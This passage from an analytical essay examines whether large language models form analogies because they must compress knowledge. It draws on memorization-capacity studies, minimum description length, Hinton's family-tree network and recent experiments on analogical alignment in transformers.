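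The weights do have room for individual works. A novel of 100,000 tokens would compress to about 270,000 bits at the same rate, which 75,000 weights could hold. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* notes that commercial language models can reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book word for word when given the opening of its first chapter. Hinton's statement that chatbots do not store strings of words is therefore too strong, at least for famous texts, which probably appear many times in the training data.

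### Is there too much knowledge?

The storage claim is about knowledge, which may need much less space than the text that conveys it. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. If they are right, a model with a trillion weights could store over a hundred times as many bits, enough to hold all of that knowledge item by item.

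Their estimate of the knowledge in those books is the weak point. They count about 20 billion words, so they allow less than 0.7 bits per word. The text of Wikipedia alone, 4.5 billion words by their count, would take roughly 18 billion bits at Chinchilla's rate of compression. They therefore assume that facts need far fewer bits than the sentences that state them. This is plausible because the same fact can appear in many sentences, but nobody has measured the difference.

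Lu and colleagues (2024) reached a very different result for Wikidata, a public database of facts. They estimated that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise all of it in 100 passes, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports. Basareh and colleagues object that Lu and colleagues trained their models too briefly to reach full capacity, so the true requirement is probably lower. The two estimates still don't settle whether a trillion weights is far more than enough or only just enough.

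Hinton's "trillions of bits" could mean binary digits or pieces of knowledge, so the phrase does not settle whether the weights could hold them all without sharing. A trillion weights at 2 to 3.6 bits each can hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits, so two or three trillion binary digits could just fit without any sharing. Two trillion pieces of knowledge, each containing as much information as a birth date in the invented biographies, would need 32 trillion bits, which is more than the weights can hold.

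### Forgetting instead of compressing

A model that runs out of room can also leave things out. Its storage is then lossy, like an MP3 file, which saves space by dropping sounds people can hardly hear. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that all language-model training is lossy in this way, with models keeping mainly what helps them predict text.

One study measured how much information a model's representations contain about the text it is reading and about the text that follows. In OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, the representations first became more informative during training, then gradually lost information about the input that did not help with prediction. Smaller models showed little of this later compression. These measurements concern the vectors a model computes for a particular text, so they do not directly show which facts its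 weights have lost.

When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk text, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 appearances, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Starting each useful passage with a special token prevented most of the loss. Models that learn from the web, where many facts are rare and much text is worthless, may therefore run short of usable capacity long before they reach 2 bits per parameter.

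The facts in the biographies were random, so the models had few regularities to exploit. Basareh and colleagues also tried facts with regularities, such as relations that hold in both directions. Their networks could store these in less space, but only after a thorough search for good training settings. With ordinary tuning, the networks needed as much space as they did for random facts. Training may therefore fail to find regularities that would save space, even when space is short.

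### Savings from grammar and common phrases

Most of the compression may also have nothing to do with analogies. Delétang and colleagues trained a model with only 3.2 million weights on the first tenth of their Wikipedia file. It compressed the whole file to 17.0% of its size, compared with 8.3% for Chinchilla, which has more than 20,000 times as many weights. The smaller model achieved about 90% of Chinchilla's reduction in file size.

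At 3.6 bits per parameter, the small model could hold about 1.4 megabytes, which is far too little for an encyclopaedia. Most of its compression must come from spelling, grammar, stock phrases and Wikipedia's page formatting. Chinchilla needed only half as many bits, and this comparison slightly understates what the larger model adds, because the small model had the advantage of training on Wikipedia alone. Knowledge of the world may account for much of the difference. But a link between compost and bombs would affect very few sentences, so a model could compress text extremely well without learning it.

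### Synapses and parameters

Hinton's comparison with the brain treats a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, as equivalent to a weight. But even weights differ in how much they can hold. Tan and colleagues added about 37,000 trainable weights to a fixed model in different places. The weights held 3.06 bits each in the layers that process one token at a time, but only 2.03 in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. None of the capacity experiments measured how many bits a synapse holds, and their method of training on random tokens until the weights are full can't be used on a brain.

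Language models also train on more language than a person hears in 200 lifetimes, according to Conklin and colleagues. This may be the main reason a person knows less than a chatbot, however efficiently the brain stores knowledge. Synapses also have to support sight, movement and much else that a text model never learns. The difference between the number of synapses and the number of weights is therefore poor evidence that models store knowledge more efficiently.

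The capacity measurements support the storage claim more strongly, but only for text. An 8-billion-weight model cannot hold its training text item by item. Existing estimates of how many bits a trillion-weight model's knowledge contains differ too much to settle whether the model could hold that knowledge item by item. Even a proven shortage of space would not show that a model links a compost heap to a bomb, because it could have dropped rare facts and saved space on grammar instead.

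## When one description of two domains is shorter than two

Hinton argues that large language models must find analogies because they must compress. This follows only if one description of two domains is shorter than two separate ones, and if training favours the shorter version.

### Minimum description length

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen published the principle of minimum description length in 1978. It treats learning as compression, and it counts the cost of the model as well as the cost of the data. The best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that minimises

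L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, and L(D | H) is the length of the data in bits when encoded using the hypothesis.

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2004) gives the example of 10,000 binary digits that repeat 0001. A one-line program can print them all, so their description is very short. The shortest program that prints 10,000 coin tosses will almost certainly contain the whole list, because the tosses have no such regularity. Most data fall in between. For points scattered around a curve, a straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to record. A polynomial that passes through all n points leaves no errors but can need n coefficients, which may take as many bits as the points themselves. The total description, including the errors, is usually shortest for a fairly simple curve with small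 errors.

The problem with L(H) is that the same hypothesis can be short in one code and long in another. One solution is to use the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data, called the data's Kolmogorov complexity. Switching to another general-purpose programming language changes this length by no more than a fixed number of bits, however long the data. But no program can find the shortest program for every set of data, and for small datasets the fixed number can outweigh everything else. In practice, researchers have to choose a more limited code, and their results depend on that choice.

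Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, applied the idea to two datasets at once in a talk that a LessWrong post, *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, transcribes. A good compressor should need no more bits for X and Y together than for X and Y separately. Sutskever called the difference shared structure:

shared structure = C(X) + C(Y) − C(X and Y together)

C is the compressed size. The measure counts everything the datasets have in common, so an English text about compost and one about bombs share some structure just because they use the same spelling and grammar.

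### Analogy as the shortest description

Some researchers have defined analogy itself in terms of description length. Cornuéjols (1996), in *Analogy as Minimization of Description Length*, worked with letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does iijjkk become?" For the answer iijjll, he added up the bits for four parts. Describing abc as a run of three successive letters takes 8 bits, the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" takes 1.6, changing "letter" to "pair of identical letters" takes 4.7, and moving the start from A to I takes 5.7. The total is 20 bits, compared with 23.3 for the more literal answer iijjkl and 29.8 for the rule "replace Cs by Ds", which leaves iijjkk unchanged.

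The theory predicts that people prefer answers with shorter descriptions. Copycat, a program for solving such puzzles, gave iijjll 81% of the time. But in Cornuéjols's table, all 26 human subjects gave iijjkl and only one gave iijjll. This is either a misprint or a failed prediction. On two other puzzles, the most popular answer had the shortest description or tied for it. Cornuéjols called the comparison inconclusive and warned that parts of his code were arbitrary.

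In *A complexity based approach for solving Hofstadter's analogies*, Murena, Dessalles and Cornuéjols (2017) discuss the puzzle "ABC is to ABD as QWE is to what?" Anyone who knows the English keyboard layout can see QWE as a run of neighbouring keys and answer QWR. Without that knowledge, QWE has no short description. Similarly, linking the compost heap to the bomb would not give a language model a shorter description of the two unless it already had a compact way to represent "speeds up its own production".

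A later paper, *Solving Analogies on Words based on Minimal Complexity Transformation* (Murena, Al-Ghossein and colleagues, 2020), directly tested whether the shortest description is an analogy. It used problems such as "rosa is to rosam as vita is to what?", where the answer is vitam. A program searched for the shortest code that would print all four words, with a minimum length set for the answer. It solved only 27.62% of about 23,000 problems, because many of the shortest codes relied on quirks of the description language and handled the two pairs of words differently.

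The researchers then allowed only codes that state one transformation and apply it to both pairs. This version solved 96.41% of a larger set of 9.2 million problems in ten languages. The sets differ, but the smaller one was not unusually hard, since an older method solved 83.44% of it. Brevity alone did not produce analogies in this experiment. The researchers also had to require a shared rule, and nobody requires that of a language model.

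Murena (2022), in *Measuring the Feasibility of Analogical Transfer using Complexity*, gives a definition that also covers domains of different kinds. A model S of the source domain is reusable for a target t if knowing S shortens the description of t by at least η bits:

min [K(M) + K(t | M)] ≥ η + min [K(M | S) + K(t | M)]

K is description length, and each minimum is taken over the possible models M of the target. The best M may differ between the two sides. If two models describe the target equally well, the more complicated one can be shorter to state once the source is known. A compressor that had already stored a description of nuclear fission might describe a compost heap as a chain reaction in the strict sense, although positive feedback fits it better.

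### A worked example

This example is invented. Suppose a domain contains ten things, and each of the 90 ordered pairs has one of 10,000 possible relations, such as "heats" or "absorbs". Naming one relation takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. One domain then takes about 1,196 bits, and two domains stored separately take about 2,392.

If the second domain has exactly the same relations as the first, we need to store only the first and a record of which thing corresponds to which. There are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to pair ten things with ten others, so recording the matching takes about 22 bits. The total falls to 1,218 bits, a saving of 49%.

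Real domains never match this well, so the code has to list exceptions. Each exception takes about 20 bits, 6.5 to identify which of the 90 pairs differs and 13.3 to give the correct relation.

| Relations that differ, out of 90 | Bits for both domains | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,218 | 1,174 |
| 20 | 1,613 | 779 |
| 40 | 2,009 | 383 |
| 59 | 2,385 | 7 |
| 90 | 2,998 | −606 |

The shared description is shorter with up to 59 exceptions, that is, when at least 31 of the 90 relations agree. A better way to list exceptions is to mark each pair as "same" or "different" with one bit, which keeps the shared description shorter even with 81 exceptions, when only nine relations agree.

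Counting the bits needed to describe the matching also filters out chance agreements. If two domains of this size are unrelated, there is a slightly better than even chance that some matching will make one relation agree. That agreement saves 13.3 bits, which is less than the 22 bits needed to describe the matching.

The example assumes that all 10,000 relations are equally common. In real text, some are much more common than others and take fewer bits to name, so sharing them saves less.

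### How little one far analogy saves

A compost heap and an atom bomb share far fewer relations than the break-even point requires. Suppose the feedback schema consists of five relations among five of the ten things, and the other 85 relations concern moisture and microbes in one domain and isotopes and detonators in the other. Matching only the five things then gives a shorter description than matching the whole domains. It takes about 23 bits to match them and about 14 to specify which pairs have the shared relations. Repeating the five relations would have taken 66 bits, so the partial match shortens the total description by about 30 bits, or just over 1%.

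If the atom bomb is instead compared with a nuclear reactor, and 70 of their 90 relations agree, the table's figures give a saving of 779 bits, about 26 times as much. A model under pressure to save space would gain far more from near analogies than from far ones, and could stop before it found the analogy with the compost heap. Real subjects also involve many more than 90 facts, so the feedback schema would make up an even smaller share of each.

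Hinton's own account contains a reply, which is that a model encodes the idea of a chain reaction only once and every domain that uses the schema shares the bits needed to store it. In the example, storing the schema takes about 80 bits, 66 for its relations and 14 for how they are arranged. Describing a domain with the schema then takes 10 bits to identify the schema, if there are 1,000 to choose from, and 15 to specify which things in the domain fill the five roles. This replaces a separate list of five relations and saves about 42 bits per domain. With two domains, the savings barely exceed the bits used to store the schema, but 300 domains together save about 12,400 bits.

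A widely used schema is therefore worth storing, but it shortens the description of any single domain only slightly. The 42 bits it saves are 3.5% of a domain's 1,196. Ten schemas of the same size, each covering different relations, would save about a third. The reply therefore works best if most of what there is to know about compost or bombs follows a limited stock of patterns that recur elsewhere, and nobody has measured how much of human knowledge follows such patterns.

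### Charging for the weights

The main objection to inferring analogy from compression is that ordinary training minimises prediction error, L(D | H), and not the number of bits in the weights, L(H). Sutskever acknowledged in his talk that a full account must also include the bits needed to describe the parameters. A 16-bit weight takes up 16 bits of memory whether or not it holds any knowledge, so storing a schema once instead of twice does not directly reduce the training loss. It helps indirectly when the model is full, because the freed space can hold something else that improves the model's predictions.

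Hinton worked on this problem three decades before GPT-4. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagined a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs for a set of training cases, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and its errors, from which the receiver can reconstruct the correct outputs. The best network makes the whole message shortest.

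The simplest way to price the weights is to assume that they follow a bell curve around zero. Large weights are then improbable and take more bits. Apart from constants, the length of the message becomes

Σ (d − y)²/2σ² + Σ w²/2s²

where d is a correct output, y the network's output, w a weight, and σ and s the assumed spreads of the errors and the weights. Minimising this sum is the same as ordinary training with weight decay. But weight decay takes no account of precision. It charges the same for a weight that has to be exact to six decimal places as for one of the same size that could be far off without doing any harm.

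Hinton and van Camp therefore added random noise to every weight and let training adjust the amount. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise carries little information. Suppose the sender and receiver expect a weight to follow a bell curve with mean m and spread s, and training gives it the mean μ and noise of spread σ. Its price is then

log(s/σ) + [σ² − s² + (m − μ)²]/2s²

with the natural logarithm, in units of about 1.44 bits. The price is zero if training leaves the weight exactly as the two expected. Once the noise is small, each halving of it adds about one bit. More noise makes the weights cheaper but the errors larger, so training has to find a balance.

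To send a noisy weight, the sender must choose a precise value for it, using a string of random bits. Once the receiver has the correct outputs, they can repeat the training, recover the noise distribution and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits therefore serve as an extra message, so their number is subtracted from the number of bits needed to send the weight. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces this "bits-back" coding to Wallace in 1990.

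Hinton and van Camp tested the method on predicting how effective certain peptide molecules are. They had only 105 training cases for a network with 521 weights. They measured error on 420 other molecules, using a scale on which always guessing the average scores 1. Without any penalty on the weights, the network scored 0.967, barely better than guessing the average. With carefully tuned weight decay it scored 0.317, and with noisy weights 0.286. The noisy weights formed three fairly sharp clusters, so many had nearly the same value and could be described briefly.

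In the same experiment, the shortest description belonged to a network that gave the average for every molecule. Its weights were all equal, except the one that set its overall output. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing weights. To avoid this result, they had to start training with the description length of the weights counted at only 5% of its full value and raise that percentage gradually.

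With so few cases, learning the real pattern took more bits than it saved. The same could happen with a far analogy if it improves too few predictions to save more bits than its weights take up.

### Weight decay and simplicity bias

*Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* later adapted this kind of training to most types of network. But developers train large language models mainly to predict text, usually with some weight decay.

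Weight decay is a poor substitute for counting bits, because a smaller weight can take more bits to write down. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well et al., 2025) compares 0.1, which is 1/10, with 0.02234, which is smaller but takes longer to write as a fraction (1,117/50,000). In principle, the digits of a single small weight could encode an entire text.

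Abudy and colleagues started with small networks that already solved six artificial languages perfectly or almost perfectly. In one language, for example, every string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. An evolutionary search then altered the networks and kept those with the best combination of prediction and penalty. If the penalty measured what it was meant to, the search should not have replaced a perfect network with a worse one.

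For a miniature version of English, the search that penalized description length shrank the network from 870 bits to 414, and its error on test sentences was 2% above the theoretical minimum. With a penalty on squared weights, as in weight decay, the network grew to 1,330 bits and its error was 21% above the minimum. Much of this difference depended on the search being able to add units. When it could change only the weights, the error on the a's and b's was about 0.1% above the minimum with either penalty.

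Abudy and colleagues also trained the networks with gradient descent, the standard method. In the three languages where they could apply it, the networks moved away from the perfect weights and got worse on test strings, with or without weight decay. They could not use gradient descent with the description-length penalty because the penalty does not change smoothly with the weights. These networks were tiny compared with a language model, so the results show that weight decay can fail to keep a network at the perfect weights, but not how often this happens in larger models.

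Gradient descent may favour simple solutions even without a penalty for complexity, a tendency called simplicity bias. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) notes that networks with far more weights than they need often generalise surprisingly well, even when training rewards only prediction. One proposed explanation involves noise similar to Hinton and van Camp's. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to the weights, so a network tends to settle where small changes to them do little harm. Such weights need less precision and therefore fewer bits.

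The 2026 evidence is mixed. Many of Song and Ye's networks learned a general rule while they still had room to memorise, but dropout and weight decay may partly explain this. Basareh and colleagues' networks saved no space on regular facts under ordinary training settings.

Even a strong simplicity bias might not produce analogies. A network could learn one simple rule for compost heaps and another for bombs, in separate weights, and predict text about both correctly. Only a bias towards a short description of the whole network would favour merging the two rules.

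Shaw and colleagues looked for a training objective that rewards short descriptions. They proved that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can have description-length objectives that come within a fixed number of bits of the best possible compression as the networks grow. They then built a practical version, which describes the weights with an adjustable mixture of bell curves, as Hinton and van Camp had done. On an algorithmic task, this objective favoured a compact, hand-built solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find such a solution. So even if training rewarded short descriptions directly, which ordinary training does not, it could miss an analogy that shortened the total description.

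## Small networks trained on domains with the same structure

The description-length argument does not show whether ordinary training ever leads a network to use one internal code for two domains. Researchers can check this in small networks, because they can build two domains with exactly the same relations, keep some facts out of training, and examine the weights.

### Hinton's family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Each tree has twelve people in three generations, and the two are identical except for the names. Colin and Charlotte are the grandchildren in the English tree, and Alfonso and Sophia have the same places in the Italian one.

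The network took a person and one of twelve relationships as input and had to name everyone who fit. For "Colin" and "aunt", it had to name both of Colin's aunts. In the family trees, 104 such questions have an answer. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and kept four for testing.

Every person had a separate input unit, so Colin's input was no more similar to Charlotte's than to Alfonso's. The inputs didn't indicate nationality, generation or branch of the family. The 24 person units fed a layer of only six units, and the twelve relationship units fed another six. Both groups of six fed a central layer of twelve units, followed by six more and then 24 output units, one for each person. The network therefore had to turn each person into a pattern across six units that was useful for every question about them.

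After 1,500 passes through the training questions, the network answered all 100 correctly. Hinton then looked at the weights leading to the six units for people. Unit 1 mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Unit 2 encoded the person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Most of the units ignored nationality, so an English person's pattern was very similar to the corresponding Italian's. None of the six encoded the person's sex, probably because it didn't affect the answers. For example, a person's aunt is female whether that person is male or female. One of the six relationship units encoded the sex of the answer instead.

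Features like these let a network store rules that each cover many facts. Hinton called these rules micro-inferences. One such rule is that an old woman's husband is also old. A unit that responds to "old" together with "husband" can make all the old people more likely answers, and the same unit works for both families.

Hinton ran the procedure twice, starting from different random weights. The network answered all four test questions correctly in one run and three of the four in the other. Simple correlations would have misled it, because the person in each test question had never appeared with the right answer during training but had appeared with other answers. For every test question, the network also slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the other family, as one would expect if most of its internal code ignored nationality.

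The experiment is direct evidence that a network can use the same internal structure to encode two domains. It is weaker evidence that the network answered the test questions by analogy with the other family, since information about the same family was often enough to answer them. For example, someone who knows that Victoria is Colin's mother and that Arthur is her brother can conclude that Arthur is Colin's uncle. A comparison with a network trained on one tree, or on two trees of different shapes, would have shown how much the second family helped, but Hinton did not report one.

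The two families also shared their relationship units. The same unit represented "aunt" in both trees, so the network did not have to learn that English and Italian aunts have the same relation to their nephews. A language model gets much less of this help from texts about compost heaps and bombs, because they mostly use different words for matching relations.

### Why networks learn broad patterns first

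Hinton wrote in 1986 that he knew of no general theory of how to generalise from a set of examples. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out exactly how deep linear networks learn. These simpler networks have several layers of weights, but their units only add up their weighted inputs. In the paper's example, the input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output lists its properties, such as "can fly".

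The course of learning depends on the table of which items have which properties. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this table into dimensions. For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one dimension separates animals from plants, another separates birds from fish, and another separates trees from flowers. Each dimension has a strength s, which is greater the more of the table it accounts for. If the starting weights are small and random, the time the network takes to learn a dimension is about

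t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the overall pace and ε is the small value from which the dimension starts. A dimension that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long. The network therefore learns to separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. With only one layer of weights, the time is τ ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on s, so the network learns all the dimensions at about the same time.

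Learning the broad patterns first causes temporary mistakes. Partway through training on the four items, the network predicts more and more strongly that a salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon and canaries are alike but not yet how they differ. This prediction weakens later in training.

An invented example shows how this could favour a pattern that two domains share. Suppose ten items in one domain have the same five properties, and ignore everything else. The strength of the dimension that captures this pattern is proportional to √(10 × 5), or about 7.1. If ten items in a second domain also have those five properties, that figure rises to √(20 × 5) = 10, and the network learns the pattern in about 30% less time. This happens because the shared pattern reduces the error faster, and it requires neither a shortage of space nor a penalty on the weights.

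The same equations imply that a linear network will not connect two domains that have no properties in common. The table then splits into two separate blocks, and each dimension belongs to only one of them. In the theory, two items have similar internal representations only if they have similar positions on the same dimensions, so the representations of items in different blocks are unrelated, even if both blocks contain the same pattern. By this reasoning, a linear network could link compost heaps and bombs only if its training data described them partly in the same terms. The result does not apply to nonlinear networks such as Hinton's.

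A weak pattern may also remain unlearned. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of K items that tend to have the same L properties, in a noisy table of N items and M properties. The network can learn the category only if

R × K × L / √(N × M) > 1

R measures how clearly the category stands out. It equals (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), where p is how often a member has a given property of the category and q is how often such a property occurs elsewhere. If p is 40% and q is 10%, R is 1. With 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, K × L must then exceed about 1,265. A category of 40 items and 40 properties is large enough, but one with only five properties would need about 253 items. This fits the earlier conclusion, based on description length, that a small schema is worth storing only if it recurs in many places.

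### Two matching sets of symbols

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed a similar test for transformers in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*. They created two sets of arbitrary symbols, called entities, with ten per set by default. They gave every ordered pair in one set a relation label drawn at random from 10,000, then copied the labels to the corresponding pairs in the other set. Each set therefore has 90 relations, the same number as in each invented domain in the description-length example.

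The network reads short sequences and must predict the last symbol. A basic fact consists of an entity, a relation and the entity that the relation leads to. A composed fact follows two relations in a row, as "mother's father" leads to a grandfather. A correspondence consists of an entity, a special symbol f and the entity's counterpart in the other set. Minegishi and colleagues call f a functor, the term in category theory for a mapping that preserves structure.

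The training data left out 10% of the composed facts and 10% of the correspondences. With ten entities in each set, the network would see nine correspondences and have to infer only one. One appendix instead describes the main setting as two sets of fifty entities, which would leave five correspondences for testing. In either case, the training data states nine tenths of the mapping explicitly. By Hinton's account, a language model isn't given the correspondences between a compost heap and an atom bomb.

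The network probably did not use elimination, which would let a person find a single missing correspondence without considering the relations. Elimination would work equally well with only 100 relation labels, but the network failed with so few. Training also works against elimination, because it makes the network less likely to answer with an entity that never appears after f.

The default model is a one-layer transformer trained without weight decay. In a run with ten entities in total, it first memorised the training facts, then learned to answer new composed questions, and finally supplied the missing correspondences. Composition was much more robust than analogy.

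| Change to the experiment | New composed facts | Missing correspondences |
|---|---|---|
| Only 100 relation labels | Still learned | Never learned |
| 90% of correspondences kept out of training | Little effect | Never learned |
| Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 | Still learned | Learned earlier |
| Weight decay of 1.0 | Still learned | Never learned |
| Vectors of 64 numbers instead of 128 | Learned more slowly | Almost never learned |
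| Vectors of 512 numbers | Learned faster | Harder to learn |
| Many basic facts missing | Still learned | Never learned |

The networks did best at analogy with vectors of 128 or 256 numbers, so performance did not steadily rise or fall with width. Deeper networks did worse at first, but Minegishi and colleagues found that they could succeed with a different learning rate. The effect of width may also depend partly on the training settings.

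The number of labels matters because, with 10,000 labels for 90 pairs, almost every label occurs only once in each set. An entity and its counterpart therefore share nine outgoing labels that hardly any other entity has, and the network could match them by these labels alone. Gentner's theory requires more than this, because it holds that people match relations as parts of a connected system.

With 100 labels, the right match is still easy to identify in principle, because true counterparts share all nine outgoing labels, while two unrelated entities share fewer than one on average. The network failed anyway, so it needs much more distinctive labels than the problem requires. Relation words such as "heats" and "causes" are common, so they are more like the 100 labels than the 10,000.

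In some runs with 1,000 labels and no weight decay, the network learned to supply the missing correspondences and later lost the ability. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that continuing to fit the training facts more closely disrupted the alignment between the two sets.

They also replaced some of the copied labels with random ones, so that the two sets no longer matched perfectly. The network got steadily worse as they replaced more labels. Far analogies, such as the one between the heap and the bomb, also match only partly.

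In another variant, the network had no functor symbol. It received three entities from one set followed by two from the other, and had to predict the entity that completed the matching group. It could learn to do this, but less accurately. The training sequences still placed corresponding entities in corresponding positions, so the network had examples of the mapping but no symbol to indicate when to apply it.

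### How the network finds a counterpart

A transformer represents each symbol by a vector, called its embedding. Minegishi and colleagues compared the embeddings of corresponding entities using a measure called Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where the sum covers all pairs of corresponding entities and hᵢ and hⱼ are their embeddings. The energy is low when counterparts are close together. It fell substantially before the network began to supply missing correspondences. In a two-dimensional projection, the two sets started out jumbled and ended up in matching arrangements.

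To answer a question, the network uses attention to copy information about the given entity to the position of f, and adds the vector for f. The result is close to the vector for the entity's counterpart:

counterpart ≈ entity + f

One vector therefore takes every entity to its partner, much like arithmetic with word vectors. Minegishi and colleagues tested this by comparing f with the difference between each pair's vectors. The two pointed in increasingly similar directions as the network improved, whether or not the correspondence was in the training data.

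Addition can map every entity to its counterpart even when the energy is high. Suppose three entities have the embeddings (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and their counterparts have (5, 5), (7, 5) and (5, 6). Adding (5, 5) finds every counterpart, although each pair contributes 50 to the energy. If the shift were (1, 1), addition would work equally well and each pair would contribute only 2. The energy also rises if all the embeddings grow longer, and most of the pairs it covers are correspondences that the network saw in training. A fall in energy is a useful sign of alignment, but the comparison with f comes closer to testing how the network answers.

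Minegishi and colleagues found another sign that the network separates an entity's set from its role. They trained a simple classifier to recognise relations from the embeddings, and it was 81.1% accurate. As the network learned, the direction of f came to affect this classifier much less. Moving along f thus changed which set an entity belonged to but had little effect on its relations. Similarly, one unit in Hinton's network mainly represented nationality, while others represented a person's place in the tree.

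### A similar pattern in Gemma 2

Minegishi and colleagues then looked for the same signs in Gemma 2, a pretrained language model from Google, in versions with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They described two small sets of symbols in the prompt. In one, e1 had relation a to e2 and relation b to e3. In the other, e6 had relation a to e4 and relation b to e7. They then matched e1 with e6 and asked the model for the counterpart of e3, which is e7.

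At each layer, they measured the energy between corresponding entities. They also applied the model's final output step to each layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see how probable each answer was at that point. In both versions, the energy fell in the later layers as the probability of the correct answer rose. The small network had shown this pattern as it trained, whereas Gemma showed it from layer to layer while processing a single prompt. Models from the Llama family gave similar results.

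The smaller Gemma model gave the correct answer a probability of 74%, but this depended on how the prompt was written. When the prompt used the notation of the small-network experiment, the probability fell to 27%, and the model gave a wrong answer a higher probability. When Minegishi and colleagues removed the letter e and the brackets that marked the entities, the probability of the correct answer fell to 9%. A model with a general ability to match relations should not be so sensitive to notation.

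They also tested the larger version on E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language. The energy between the original pair and the correct option fell across the layers, and the probability of the correct option then rose. They describe this measurement only for correct options, so it is hard to know whether the model was aligning analogous pairs or making all pairs more alike.

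These results concern how Gemma processes relations given in the prompt. Because the symbols are arbitrary, the prompts test whether it can align two new structures, not whether training had already given two familiar subjects a shared representation. The evidence is also correlational, and Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test whether changing the alignment directly changes the answers.

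### Similarity before attributes

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, studied a simpler kind of inference and proved when a network will make it. Suppose a network learns two similarity premises (chairs are used for resting, and sofas are used for resting) and an attribution premise (sofas are furniture). The conclusion, which never appears in training, is that chairs are furniture. Xu and colleagues measure whether the network draws this conclusion, not whether such conclusions are true.

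This is close to literal similarity as Gentner defines it, because chairs and sofas share a property and belong to one category, and the inference does not depend on a system of relations. The results are therefore more relevant to how a network applies a fact about one thing to a similar thing than to how it might match a heap with a bomb.

The network in the proof is a simplified transformer with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. The symbols start with unrelated vectors of equal length. Training adjusts the attention layer first and then the linear layer. The theorem guarantees that if the network trains on all the premises together and the similarity premises appear often enough, then with high probability it will at some point fit the training data closely and draw every conclusion correctly. The internal vectors for each pair, such as chair and sofa, then point in almost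 the same direction.

A simplified calculation shows why. Every possible answer has an output vector. Learning that chairs are used for resting pulls the internal vector for "chair" towards the output vector for "resting", and learning the same about sofas pulls the internal vector for "sofa" towards it too. Because the starting weights are very small, these pulls determine almost all of each internal vector. When the linear layer later learns to answer "furniture" for a sofa, it gives the same answer for a chair.

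In joint training, the attribution premise also pulls "sofa" towards the output vector for "furniture", c. Suppose b and c have equal length and are at right angles, and each similarity premise appears κ times as often as the attribution premise. The internal vectors are then roughly

chair = κb and sofa = κb + c

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is κ/√(κ² + 1), which is 0.71 for κ = 1 and 0.95 for κ = 3. Xu and colleagues used κ = 3 in their experiments and measured 0.92 in the one-layer network. Their proof requires κ to be large, but they report that networks also produce the conclusions when κ is 1.

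The order of training makes a large difference. If the network learns both similarity premises first, "chair" and "sofa" both move towards b, and what it later learns about sofas also applies to chairs. If it instead first learns that chairs are used for resting and that sofas are furniture, "chair" moves towards b and "sofa" towards c, so the two vectors end up nearly at right angles. The network can then learn that sofas are used for resting without bringing the vectors together. Xu and colleagues prove that in this case it fits all the premises but does no better than guessing on the conclusions.

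The proof holds the attention layer fixed during the second phase, which makes it harder for the network to correct the early separation. But the failure does not depend entirely on this restriction. In the experiments, all of GPT-2's weights could change throughout training, and it still drew only 0.7% of the conclusions when it learned the second similarity premise last.

| Model | All premises together | Attribution last | Similarity last |
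|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, artificial data | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2, artificial data | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B, sentences | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, sentences | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B, sentences | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The percentages are how often each model drew the conclusion. The Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on large amounts of text, and Xu and colleagues trained them further on sentences like those about chairs and sofas. These models probably knew beforehand that chairs are furniture, so their scores do not measure how much they inferred from the premises. The differences between the training orders are more informative, because each model started with the same knowledge in all three.

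In most comparisons, the conditions ranked in the same order on internal similarity as on success, but the measurements are less clear in the pretrained models. In the two smaller ones, every similarity score was above 0.6, even when the model had learned the similarity premise last. The usual measure separated the conditions poorly in Qwen-3-8B, so Xu and colleagues kept only the strongest 20% of activations in certain layers, which gave scores of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.27. The results would support the theory more strongly if the same measure had worked equally well in every model.

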